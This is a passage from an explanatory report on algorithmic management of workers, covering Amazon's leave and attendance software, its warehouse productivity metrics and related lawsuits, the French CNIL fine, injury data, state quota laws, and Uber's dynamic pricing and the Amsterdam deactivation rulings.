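Software was only part of the problem. An outside assessment found that the staff who answered workers' calls didn't understand the leave process and regularly gave wrong information. Bethany Reyes, whom Amazon had put in charge of fixing the problems, called the mistaken dismissals "the most dire issue that you could have". The company was hiring hundreds of people and planned to link the programs permanently by March 2022. The Markup (2022) later spoke to six workers, besides the one at the centre of its report, who had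 struggled to get adequate leave.

Regulators have since brought several cases, and in some they blame people more than software. Fortune (2022) reported that New York State's human rights agency had accused Amazon of letting warehouse managers override its own consultants when they recommended adjustments for pregnant or disabled workers. In Washington State, the head of the labour agency found that Amazon had retaliated against an employee, Leslie Tullis, for taking domestic violence leave. Amazon had no policy matching the state's law when it granted her leave, so she spent up to eight hours a week managing the leave. Amazon told the Times that it fired her over her performance while she was not on leave. *Amazon Urges Wash. Panel To Reverse Retaliation Finding* (Clough, 2024) covers the company's appeal.

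The most detailed allegations about automation are in New Jersey Attorney General's *Platkin v. Amazon* (2025). Over two years, workers in the state's warehouses made more than 27,000 requests for adjustments, such as lighter duties, because of pregnancy or disability. The state alleges that Amazon automatically closes a request if medical paperwork doesn't arrive within seven days, and puts workers on unpaid leave while it considers their requests. It also alleges that Amazon's central leave team passes on a warehouse's refusal without checking it. The case was still under way in August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

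Workers have also sued. Cayla Lyster, who has a disability, alleges that Amazon put her on unpaid leave she didn't want, deducted the absence from her balance and then threatened to fire her. Her lawyers at A Better Balance say that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, found in her favour and concluded that the deductions had a "chilling effect" on her use of her rights. Robert Gillard alleged that workers collected points for approved medical and military leave. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon, Employee Settle Bias Class Action Over Attendance Policy* (2026) reported a settlement in March 2026, so his claim remains undecided.

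In September 2026, four former employees filed a proposed nationwide class action against Amazon. One of them, Jennifer Hatch, says the company cut her balance when she left work early to go to hospital during a high-risk pregnancy, and later fired her over attendance. Amazon denies the accusations and says it approved more than 99.9% of pregnancy-related requests over the past year (Savage 2026, *Lawsuit*). That figure is hard to reconcile with the state's account, unless Amazon leaves out requests it closed for missing paperwork.

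### Why refusals need a person

People who sell or advise on leave systems mostly want a person to check refusals. Brown & Brown, an insurance broker, accepts in *The Role of AI in Leave Management* that software may approve a claim on defined factors, but wants a person to review any adverse decision before the employee hears of it. The Disability Management Employer Coalition, a professional body, has asked lawmakers to require human review of such decisions, according to BriefGlance's *AI in HR* (2026). AbsenceSoft, which makes leave software, goes further in *HR Tech 101* (2024) and opposes letting AI approve or deny leave.

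Having a person review only the refusals costs little. If we accept Paycom's figure of $12.15 per request, a company that gets 1,000 requests a year and whose rules approve 900 would spend $1,215 reviewing the refusals, compared with $12,150 for reviewing every request. The company would keep 90% of the saving, and a person would look at every case before anyone lost a day off.

The reviewer's main job is to judge cases that the rules can't settle. On *Take It or Leave It*, a podcast from the law firm Seyfarth, Lori Welty of the leave-software company FINEOS gives the example of a worker who requests leave too late. The law requires notice if the worker could have foreseen the leave, and somebody has to hear why the request was late. Stein likewise argues that a person needs to analyze the steps where the law tells employers to act "reasonably."

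Welty would also keep AI away from the arithmetic, because conventional calculators already do it reliably. In AbsenceSoft's 2024 test, ChatGPT calculated one week of leave for a hypothetical employee instead of ten. Today's models are much better, but a fixed formula is still easier to check.

A language model may be more useful at the start of the process. Microsoft's *Using AI Agents to review leave requests*, a demonstration scenario, describes an agent that takes requests in ordinary language, checks them against policy and alerts personnel staff to high-risk cases. If Carla could write that she was going into hospital, such an agent might identify her request as medical leave, which the menu did not. It would need testing, though, because the AI agents that managed two real shops approved every request for time off.

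Reviewing only refusals would miss some decisions that need checking. A request that Amazon closes after seven days may not count as a refusal, and an attendance point does not. An approval can be wrong too, if the software deducts a protected medical day from someone's holiday allowance. Review also achieves little when the reviewer only passes on somebody else's answer, as New Jersey alleges Amazon's leave team does.

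### How often the software gets it wrong

The Times' interviews and the legal complaints show how errors happen, but not how common they are. New Jersey's investigators came closer to measuring their frequency by examining a random sample of the 27,000 requests. But even a perfect sample from one company can't separate the effects of the software from those of badly trained staff or a strict policy.

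If a company automated leave decisions in some branches before others, researchers could better compare how many requests the branches refused, how quickly workers got an answer, and how many points somebody later had to delete. Without such a comparison, it is unclear whether software refuses ordinary holiday requests more often than managers do, or whether its mistakes are just easier to see.

Decision logs would still omit workers who never made a request. Lyster's lawyers argue that Amazon's deductions discourage workers from requesting adjustments. If so, a system's approval rate could be high partly because the workers with the most to lose had stopped applying, and only a survey of workers would find them.

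## Amazon's warehouse productivity targets

Amazon's attendance software records whether warehouse workers have turned up, and barcode scanners track their work during the shift. Amazon uses the scans to calculate a *rate*, the number of items a worker handles per hour, and *time off task*, the periods when the scanner registers nothing. Workers who do badly on either measure can be coached, warned or dismissed.

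*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes this system from the workers' side. Cheon followed three online forums for warehouse staff over two years and interviewed 16 workers from 16 American warehouses. She had no access to the buildings and interviewed no managers, and people who post about their jobs online may be unhappier than their colleagues. The interviews are good evidence of how workers experience the targets, but weaker evidence of how the software works.

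### From a scan to a rate

Every item, shelf, container and workstation carries a barcode, and so does every worker's badge. Scanning the badge at the start of a shift tells the system who is working and on which task. A stower, who puts goods on shelves, then scans each item and the place where it goes. A picker, who collects goods for orders, scans the location and then the item. Each scan adds a record with a time on it, and

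rate = items scanned ÷ hours worked.

Workers on the forums said the standard for new pickers was a little over 200 items an hour and the expectation in peak season was 420. A picker has 18 seconds for each item at 200 an hour and less than nine at 420.

One interviewee said that the calculation counts rest breaks as working time. If so, a picker who must average 200 items an hour over a ten-hour shift with two 15-minute breaks has nine and a half hours to pick 2,000 items. She has to pick about 211 an hour to make up for the breaks.

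The formula also counts every item as one, whether it is a chocolate bar or a popcorn machine. If a conveyor belt stops, the rate drops although the worker did nothing wrong. Work that involves no scanning, such as restocking workstations or training new staff, goes unrecorded unless the people in these "indirect" roles, or their managers, enter a code by hand. One trainer told Cheon that without the code she would appear to be doing nothing.

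Workstation monitors display each worker's rate all day. One worker disliked seeing a fluctuating and often inaccurate number. Another said that reaching 99.6% of the target still counted as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse.

### Time off task

Time off task starts to accumulate when too long passes between two scans. Interviewees put the limit at between two and five minutes, so a trip to a distant toilet can count.

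Suppose a picker's scanner logs her out at 10:00. She notices at the next shelf, logs back in and scans an item at 10:06. The system shows six minutes of inactivity. Her manager may then ask her to explain the gap, which workers call "bridging" it. If the manager believes her, the time no longer counts against her. If not, she may get a verbal warning, which the manager can escalate.

One interviewee said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal. Internal documents from Amazon's warehouse on Staten Island, New York, published by the news site Motherboard in 2022, set the same limit for a single day. They also allowed a written warning after one day with 30 minutes of time off task, and dismissal after three such days within a year. Amazon had announced in June 2021 that it would average time off task over a longer period, so these thresholds may no longer apply. It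 said then that the measure was mainly meant to find equipment problems, and only secondarily to find underperforming workers.

### What the software decides

In 2019 The Verge published a letter from a lawyer for Amazon describing how the company dismissed people at a warehouse in Baltimore. According to the letter, Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations regarding quality or productivity" without input from supervisors. Amazon had dismissed about 300 people there for low productivity in a little over a year. The company told The Verge that supervisors could override the process, and denied that it dismissed anyone through an automatic system.

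Both statements can be true. The letter seems to describe automated decisions that a supervisor had the power to stop.

Cheon and Erickson's interviewees, who worked at Amazon later, describe more human involvement. The software measures each worker's rate and flags gaps in activity, and a manager decides whether to excuse them. Unexplained gaps stay on the record, so the worker has to persuade the manager. Several interviewees therefore thought it important to get on well with their managers. One, whom the system had wrongly recorded as taking an hour's break, said she was lucky that her manager believed her.

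Managers can also edit the records. One worker said some managers hide hours in the system to make their team's throughput look better. Cheon and Erickson conclude that managers, rather than the software, are the main source of unpredictability for warehouse staff. As with Cook County's timekeepers, managers' power to correct a record protects workers from a faulty scanner but makes the results less consistent.

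Amazon says that it has no fixed quotas, and that it judges people over a long period, against their colleagues, and taking their experience into account. Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, wrote to shareholders in 2021 that the company dismissed fewer than 2.6% of employees a year for inability to do the job. The Baltimore figure was much higher, at more than a tenth of that warehouse's staff. Both figures can be right, because Bezos was describing a much larger workforce in a later period, but they suggest that the risk of dismissal varied a great deal between sites.

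Ranking workers against their colleagues can be harder on them than a fixed quota. In a hypothetical team, five pickers have rates of 190, 200, 210, 220 and 230 items an hour, and the slowest gets a warning. If everyone speeds up by 20 items an hour the next month, the slowest worker now picks 210 but is still last, even though that rate would have met a fixed quota of 195. Someone is always last in a ranking, however fast the team becomes, and nobody can know at the start of a shift what rate will be safe.

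### How workers beat the count

Because the scanner measures scans, workers can improve their numbers by changing how they scan. A stower with ten copies of the same book is supposed to scan a book, put it on the shelf, scan the shelf and repeat this for each copy. One interviewee scans one book and the shelf ten times in a row, then puts the whole pile away at once. The system registers ten very fast stows. Another interviewee prints the barcodes for items and locations and scans them where she stands, so she doesn't have to walk back and forth as the computer directs.

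Pickers who get a route with long distances between items can log out and wait about five minutes for the system to give the route to someone else. When they log back in, they will probably get a better one. The colleague who gets the bad route loses part of what the first picker gains.

Workers use other tricks to get more rest. Opening a menu on the picking screen stops the timer that counts the time since the last scan, and some workers do this before going to the toilet. A friend at the next station may stow an item on an absent colleague's scanner so that no gap appears. Some people leave one item ready to scan before a break and scan it as soon as they return, which makes the break slightly longer. Workstations have no chairs, so workers sit on cases of bottled water. Taking extra rest can be risky, and one interviewee had friends whom Amazon fired for sitting in the break room while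 clocked in.

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks through the sociologist Michael Burawoy's idea of the *work game*. Burawoy, who worked in a factory, saw machine operators turn beating their quota into a contest. The game made dull work bearable and also made them work harder for the company. Warehouse tricks similarly give workers some control over how they work and in what order, while most of the tricks help them keep a high rate. This explains why workers would find clever ways to meet a target they resent. The idea fits the rest-seeking tricks less well, since these take time back from Amazon.

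If some of the fastest stowers on a team get their rates partly by scanning in batches, the ranking reflects skill at gaming the system as well as skill at stowing, and an honest worker ranks lower than her stowing skill warrants. Amazon may also base its expectations on rates that nobody reached while following the instructions.

The researchers found little collective resistance. Workers learned tricks more from strangers online than from the people beside them, because the pace and layout leave few chances to talk. But the sample could easily miss organising elsewhere. Workers at the Staten Island warehouse voted in 2022 to form a union.

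### The French case

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, examined whether this kind of monitoring complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. After press reports and employee complaints, it inspected Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses. On 27 December 2023 it fined the company €32 million, about 3% of Amazon's French turnover according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024).

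CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) accepts that Amazon's business can justify using scanners and measuring work precisely. The authority objected to three indicators:

- *Stow machine gun* recorded an error when a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- *Idle time* recorded any period of ten minutes or more in which a scanner was inactive.
- *Latency under ten minutes* recorded interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

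An employer can process personal data without consent on the basis of its "legitimate interest", but only if the processing doesn't intrude excessively on the people concerned. The CNIL held that these three indicators were too intrusive. Together they let Amazon track a person's work to the second, and employees could have to justify even a very short pause. Amazon already had plenty of other real-time data for managing quality and safety.

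The CNIL also faulted Amazon for keeping all the indicators for 31 days. Supervisors can use live data to help a struggling worker or move someone to a busier task, and the CNIL thought weekly totals were enough for weekly appraisals and training. Smaller breaches concerned video surveillance and Amazon's failure to properly inform temporary workers about the data collection until April 2020.

Amazon called the conclusions "factually incorrect", according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. On 23 December 2025 the court ruled that all three indicators were lawful, but upheld the finding on retention because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for so long. It cut the fine to €15 million. ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the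 association of the EU's supreme administrative courts, summarises the judgment.

The court and the CNIL disagreed partly about what the indicators do. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that the court saw the 1.25-second rule as a way to catch storage mistakes. The rule flags people for working too fast, so it doesn't pressure them to speed up, and it covers only one of four main tasks. It might also flag a stower who quickly scans ten books in a row. The court found the idle-time indicator proportionate because it ignores pauses shorter than ten minutes and doesn't govern legal breaks.

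The disagreement is clearest over the third indicator. The CNIL described it as recording any interruption of one to ten minutes, which would include a mid-morning trip to the toilet. The court described it as covering only the minutes just before and after a scheduled break, so it would record late returns and little else.

The judgment restricts how long Amazon may keep detailed records far more than it restricts what Amazon may measure. This still helps workers, because a manager can't search four weeks of scans for one bad morning to use against them. But the case was about data, and neither the CNIL nor the court ruled on how fast Amazon may require pickers in France to work.

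### Injuries and strain

The US Senate's labour committee, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* in December 2024. The committee's majority staff had interviewed more than 100 workers and obtained internal Amazon documents. They found that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses.

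These two figures look inconsistent, but Amazon is so large that it raises the average. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, calculated from official records that in 2022 Amazon had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, against 3.2 at other warehouses. A serious injury here is one that leads to time off or lighter duties. Amazon employed about 36% of the industry's workers, so the average for the whole industry was

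0.36 × 6.6 + 0.64 × 3.2 ≈ 4.4.

Amazon's rate was therefore about 50% above the average and just over twice everybody else's. The second comparison is more informative because the average includes Amazon.

Amazon objects that most warehouses are small and do different work, and prefers to compare itself with warehouse employers that have at least 1,000 staff. Size does matter, since a huge site that ships single items by the million involves more repetitive handling than a small depot that moves pallets. But Amazon must make up an even larger share of the big employers than of the whole industry, so its rate will be close to their average almost regardless of how safe its warehouses are. A fairer test would compare Amazon with other large online retailers and leave Amazon out of the average. The company also says that it records even minor injuries diligently, which would raise its rate relative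 to employers that record fewer of theirs. That could explain part of the gap, but record-keeping elsewhere would have to be very poor to explain a twofold difference in serious injuries.

None of these comparisons shows that the targets cause the injuries. Better evidence comes from Amazon's own studies. Early in the pandemic, the company stopped disciplining people for missing their rates and gave them more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, found that both changes lowered the risk of injury. According to the Senate staff, the team recommended keeping the changes and Amazon's leaders refused. A second project, Elderwand, estimated how many times a picker could repeat the same movements in a shift before the risk of injury increased. Amazon studied how this limit might affect customers and didn't adopt it.

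Amazon said that the Senate report was factually wrong and that a second internal team had reviewed Soteria's methods and found its conclusions invalid. The pandemic is a plausible reason to doubt Soteria's findings, because it changed staffing, order volumes and distancing rules at the same time as discipline. Amazon also cited a 2024 ruling by a judge in Washington State that the state's safety regulator had failed to prove that the pace of work at the company's warehouses was dangerous. On balance, the evidence still suggests that pace is a cause of injuries. Faster repetition is a well-established risk factor for strains, and Amazon's own researchers concluded that pace was a cause using better data than any outsider has.

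For *Pain Points*, a University of Illinois Chicago study, Gutelius and Pinto (2023) surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states. Of these, 41% said they had been injured working there, rising to 51% among those with more than three years in the job. In the month before the survey, 69% had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion. About half felt burned out, and 41% said they felt pressure, always or most of the time, to work faster.

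The researchers recruited people through social media advertisements, and workers in pain may well have been more likely to respond. Amazon dismissed the results as a social media survey by groups with an ulterior motive. The 41% also can't be compared with the official rates, because it covers a person's whole time at Amazon, while the official figures cover a single year and leave out injuries that needed only first aid. The survey is more useful on strain, which no official record covers. Its finding on unpaid time off is worrying because, under Amazon's attendance system, workers who use up their unpaid balance to recover from exhaustion move closer to dismissal.

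Injury rates have fallen since those surveys and reports began. Amazon says its recordable injury rate fell by about a third between 2019 and 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* records a third consecutive annual fall across private industry, so some of Amazon's recent improvement may reflect a wider trend. In December 2024 Amazon settled several federal safety cases by paying $145,000 and agreeing to take steps against strain injuries across its American warehouses. The federal safety regulator, OSHA, renewed its programme of warehouse inspections for five years in August 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026).

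### State laws on quotas

California passed the first law on warehouse quotas, AB 701, in 2021, and it took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, who must give each worker a written description of every quota that applies to her, including the number of tasks, the period for completing them and the penalty for falling short. A worker who believes a quota broke the law can ask for the last 90 days of her speed data. If the employer punishes her within 90 days of such a request or a complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

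The law bars quotas that stop people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there and back) or following safety rules, but it sets no maximum speed. It also forbids employers to punish anyone for missing an undisclosed quota. Whether a rate is legal therefore depends on what it leaves time for. At 200 items an hour, a picker who takes five minutes to go to the toilet falls about 17 items behind, which she could make up over the rest of a shift. At 420 an hour she falls 35 behind, and has less than nine seconds per item to catch up.

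New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed with similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average. Amazon raises that average, so its warehouses are less likely to reach the threshold than if the state compared them only with other companies' warehouses.

The clearest case of enforcement was in June 2024, when California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for 59,017 violations at two warehouses east of Los Angeles. Amazon argued that it didn't need to describe its quotas in writing because it evaluated workers against their peers. The commissioner rejected this, since workers under this system face discipline for missing a speed they were never told. Amazon said it would appeal. If a ranking counts as a quota, Amazon must turn it into a number that workers can see in advance. Otherwise,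 any employer can escape the law by ranking workers instead of setting a target.

New York State passed a law on quotas in 2022 and another in 2024 that requires warehouse employers to reduce strain injuries. Members of the Amazon Labor Union, which represents workers at the 6,000-person Staten Island warehouse, say Amazon has sidestepped one law and ignored the other. One member, Wajdy Bzezi, developed a hand condition in 2024 after repeatedly reaching for items on a metal shelf, and couldn't work for nearly a year and a half. These accounts come from *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which funds the union's campaign.

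In October 2026, a coalition of labour and community groups asked New York's labour department to investigate safety violations at Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026), and the department opened an investigation at the warehouse in early November. Its inspectors can check whether disclosing quotas changes how fast people work, which researchers have not yet measured well. Because the state laws took effect at different times and large warehouses report their injuries to OSHA every year, researchers could repeat the kind of comparison that Harknett and colleagues made for Seattle's scheduling law and see whether injuries fell faster in states with quota laws than in states without them.

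## Uber and other work platforms

Amazon sets the hours and pace of its warehouse staff, while ride-hailing and delivery platforms let people log in when they like. But the platforms' software assigns jobs, sets pay and can help end a worker's access. Uber is the most studied of these platforms.

### From an offer to a blocked account

A driver who opens Uber's app and makes herself available is on *standby*. When nearby passengers request rides, dispatch software considers a group of passengers and a group of drivers together and looks for the best set of pairs, a method Uber calls batched matching. A matched driver gets an offer and has a short time to accept it. If she does, she collects the passenger, drives to the destination and gets paid, and the passenger can rate her. If Uber concludes that she has committed fraud, it may *deactivate* her, which means blocking her account and ending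 her access to work.

For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Binns, Stein and colleagues spent two years working with British Uber drivers and studying their data. The paper and the court cases below show how little of this cycle a driver can see.

| Step | What the driver sees | What she doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Her pay for the trip | The passenger's fare, and why the software chose her |
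| Rating | Her average score | How Uber arrived at it |
| Weekly summary | Her earnings and, since the winter of 2024–25, Uber's average share | Uber's share of each trip |
| Deactivation | A notice that Uber has found fraud | The data and reasoning behind it |

Uber also forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid.

Drivers guess at what they aren't told about the software. One told the researchers that when trip offers stop, drivers wonder whether rejecting the last two trips was the cause, and then accept the next one "whether it suits me or not". The study doesn't establish whether Uber's software penalises refusals, but drivers who believe it does will refuse fewer trips even if it doesn't.

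### Pay by the mile and pay by the trip

Uber used to calculate fares with a simple formula:

fare = base charge + rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes.

In Britain, Uber kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. With a base charge of £2 and rates of £1.20 a mile and 20p a minute, a ten-mile trip that took half an hour would cost £20, of which the driver would get £15 after Uber took 25%. At busy times a "surge" multiplier raised the fare and the driver's pay by the same proportion, so at 1.5 times the normal rate the passenger would pay £30 and the driver would get £22.50.

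In early 2023 Uber introduced *dynamic pricing* in London, and by that summer it had spread across the country. Software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. One ten-mile trip might cost the passenger £30 and pay the driver £16, which leaves Uber with 47% of the fare. Another ten-mile trip might cost £14 and pay £15, so Uber loses £1.

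When drivers received a fixed share of each fare, they earned more whenever a passenger paid more. Now Uber can raise a fare and keep the whole increase. Drivers still get a specific offer and can turn it down, but they can no longer check it against a published rate.

### What 258 drivers' records show

British drivers can't see fares in the app, but data protection law entitles them to a copy of the data Uber holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers, requests this data on drivers' behalf. Binns and colleagues analysed the records of 258 drivers who volunteered their data, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each driver's data came as 40 to 45 files, and the researchers had to match payments to trips by timestamp.

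The researchers calculated Uber drivers' hourly pay in two ways. The first uses Uber's definition of working time, which counts only the time a driver spends going to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The second uses the broader definition that the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, which includes standby. After adjusting for inflation, hourly pay by Uber's definition fell 3%, from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. By the broader definition it fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. Drivers pay for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of these amounts.

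Longer waits account for roughly four-fifths of the drop in pay by the broader definition. Drivers spent about 60% of their working time on activities that Uber pays for before the change (22.20 ÷ 37.01) and about 53% afterwards. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay by the broader definition would have fallen only to about £21.50.

Dynamic pricing may not have caused the longer waits. Drivers in the study complained that Uber had recruited thousands of new drivers, and passenger demand may have changed too. The researchers say their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability.

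The change in Uber's share of fares is easier to attribute to dynamic pricing, although the files lacked fares for the year just before dynamic pricing began. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the commission had risen from around 25% to 29%. The 29% figure is the median, and the mean stayed at 25% because trips on which Uber takes little or loses money pull it down. For example, if Uber takes 30% of four fares and 5% of a fifth, its median share is 30% and its mean share is 25%.

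Averaging the percentage Uber takes from each trip can also understate its share of total fares. The researchers found that Uber takes a larger percentage of more expensive trips. If it took 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share would be 25%, but it would keep £17 of the £50, or 34%.

They estimate that the amount Uber keeps for each hour of a driver's trip time rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. This increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. Uber was still taking 20% at the start of the first period, and the pandemic depressed demand for much of it. The figures also don't appear to allow for inflation, which raised British retail prices by more than a quarter between the midpoints of the two periods.

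To measure predictability, the researchers trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay in the next, using more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored the models with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. Models trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. Models trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, far worse than guessing the average, so drivers could suddenly no longer rely on what they had learned about the value of a trip. Models trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips. Pay had become predictable again, at least for a model with data from many drivers, though a single driver working from memory would take longer to learn the new pattern.

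Of 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The two groups had similar hours and experience, but those who earned more tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

Uber told the BBC that it did not recognise the figures and that some claims were "totally false". It said its British drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025 and that its average weekly share had been stable for years (BBC, *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*). The total doesn't resolve the dispute over hourly pay, because it grows with the number of drivers. Uber's claim about its share is consistent with the study's mean, though Uber, unlike the study, calculates its share after subtracting passenger discounts and third-party fees.

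The volunteers are a small part of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers, and drivers who sign up with a campaign group may have had more trouble with the company than others. But the records come from Uber's own systems, so an unhappy driver could not have exaggerated them. An American project, *FairFare* (2025), collected data on 76,625 rides from 45 drivers and found an average take of 30%. Its data run from 2017 to 2024 and mix old and new pay systems, so they can't show whether the take changed.

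TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that Worker Info Exchange wants dynamic pay banned and drivers paid for all working time. Judging by the drivers' records, paying for standby time would make up more of the loss than banning dynamic pay would.

### The value of choosing one's hours

In return for this uncertainty, drivers can work when they like. In *The Value of Flexible Work*, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019) estimated what this freedom was worth to American Uber drivers, using data on nearly 200,000 of them from September 2015 to April 2016.

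The estimate is based on the *reservation wage*, the lowest pay for which someone will work in a given hour. A driver who works on Tuesday for an expected $15 an hour but stays home on Saturday, when she could expect $25, must value her time more on Saturday.

Suppose a driver expects to earn $20 in each of four hours. Her reservation wages, the least she would accept for each hour, are $10, $12, $30 and $15. The third is the highest because she has to collect her children then. If she can log off for that hour, she earns $10, $8 and $5 more than her reservation wages in the other three, a gain of $23. If she has to work all four hours, she loses $10 on the third and her gain falls to $13.

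Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. They also estimated that drivers would work less than a third as many hours for the same pay if their schedules were inflexible.

Uber supplied the data for Chen and colleagues' (2017) working paper and employed one of them, and another held stock options from an earlier job at the company. They write that Uber could check how they presented confidential information but could not dispute their findings. A larger limitation is that the data come from the era of fixed rates, when a driver could estimate what an hour would pay. Flexibility is worth less to someone who can't tell which hours are worth working. Uber drivers also chose this kind of job, so they may value flexibility more than other workers do. The paper cites a hiring experiment at a call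 centre in which the average applicant would give up little pay for flexible hours, though some would give up much more.

The same freedom contributes to the long waits. According to the working paper, Uber doesn't limit how many drivers can log in, so pay can be low. A limit would shorten drivers' waits for passengers, but it would also stop some drivers from logging in when they were free to work. One driver who met Binns and colleagues suggested that Uber could instead advise drivers which hours to work, so that they could plan around demand. Uber has little financial reason to reduce waiting, since it doesn't pay drivers for that time. Drivers lose income when demand is low, much as shop workers do when their employer can cancel a shift without paying them.

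### Free hours and little say on the job

A worker can be free to choose her hours and still have little control over the work itself. An Uber driver can take a day off without asking anyone, which few shop workers can do. But once she logs in, software assigns her passengers and sets her pay, and passengers' ratings put pressure on how she behaves.

The small choices that remain may make the work feel freer than it is. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarises research by Cameron (2024), which found that ride-hailing apps offer drivers constant but limited choices. Making these choices, including trying to trick the software, gives drivers a sense of skill and agency that aligns them with the platform's aims.

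Workers also have less freedom over their hours if the platform uses past performance to decide who gets work. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that poorly ranked couriers at the food-delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodora lost access to the best shifts and could choose only from what better-ranked couriers had left. Platforms can choose how much control to exert. *Algorithmic management in limbo* (2026), a study of 23 platforms, found that some use their software mainly to control workers, while others use it mainly to match them with jobs and leave them more autonomy.

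Dutch courts have disagreed about whether this mixture makes Uber drivers employees. The Amsterdam District Court (2021) held that drivers had employment contracts, and described Uber's role as "modern employer authority". Its reasons included the disciplining effect of ratings, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber*. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected employee status for Uber drivers as a group. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, write that the appeal court stressed signs of entrepreneurship, such as having several sources of income and being free to work for rival platforms. The appeal court gave more weight than the district court to what drivers can do outside the app.

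### The Amsterdam rulings on deactivation

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers, mostly from London, had brought against Uber and its rival Ola. Their union and Worker Info Exchange supported them.

The drivers asked how the companies' software matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the chance that a driver was committing fraud, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary (Metikoš, 2023). They relied on the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. Four of them had lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud without speaking to them or hearing their side.

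Uber argued in its defence that people had made the decisions. Its software flagged possible fraud, and then a risk team investigated. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the lower court noted that two members of that team had to agree before Uber deactivated anyone. The court accepted this as meaningful human involvement.

Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that the appeal court found the human checks were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains why. Uber said that its staff in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand, but it didn't show what they had done. The court could not identify any case in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

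Requiring two people to agree adds little if both see only the evidence that the software picked out and neither hears the driver's explanation. The burden was on Uber to show that the Kraków team had investigated, so a company that wants to rely on human review needs records of what its reviewers examined and how often they overruled the software.

The court ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors were behind the decisions and their relative weights, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court held that they could protect those secrets without withholding everything. It rejected one driver's request.

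Uber did not comply in full. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

Metikoš calls the rulings a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that software makes alone. A driver whose case gets a meaningful human check has no such right, even if an algorithm's score almost entirely determined the outcome. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that makes its human review meaningful no longer has to explain its software. Workers may still be better off with a good reviewer, but they need the explanation to judge the quality of the review.

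Workers who label images or transcribe speech on web platforms, many of them in poorer countries, have fewer ways than Uber drivers to challenge software. The London drivers could sue in Amsterdam because Uber runs its international business from there. If an automated check rejects a Nairobi worker's task, the worker may not know who the client is, and would have to pursue a company on another continent over a few cents. The work is also badly paid. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, paid Kenyan staff less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text. Sama's workers had an employer nearby, while people who take such tasks through a platform compete with workers in many other countries and, like drivers on standby, often get nothing for time spent waiting.

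### Strict control and clear rules

An explanation might also help workers do the job better. Arunkumar, Nivethitha and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Algorithms Manage Humans* that strict software can work well if its rules are clear, and that the worst case is a "murky middle", where software constrains workers without making clear what they should do. Their survey of 464 Indian drivers and couriers found a U-shaped relationship between control and performance.

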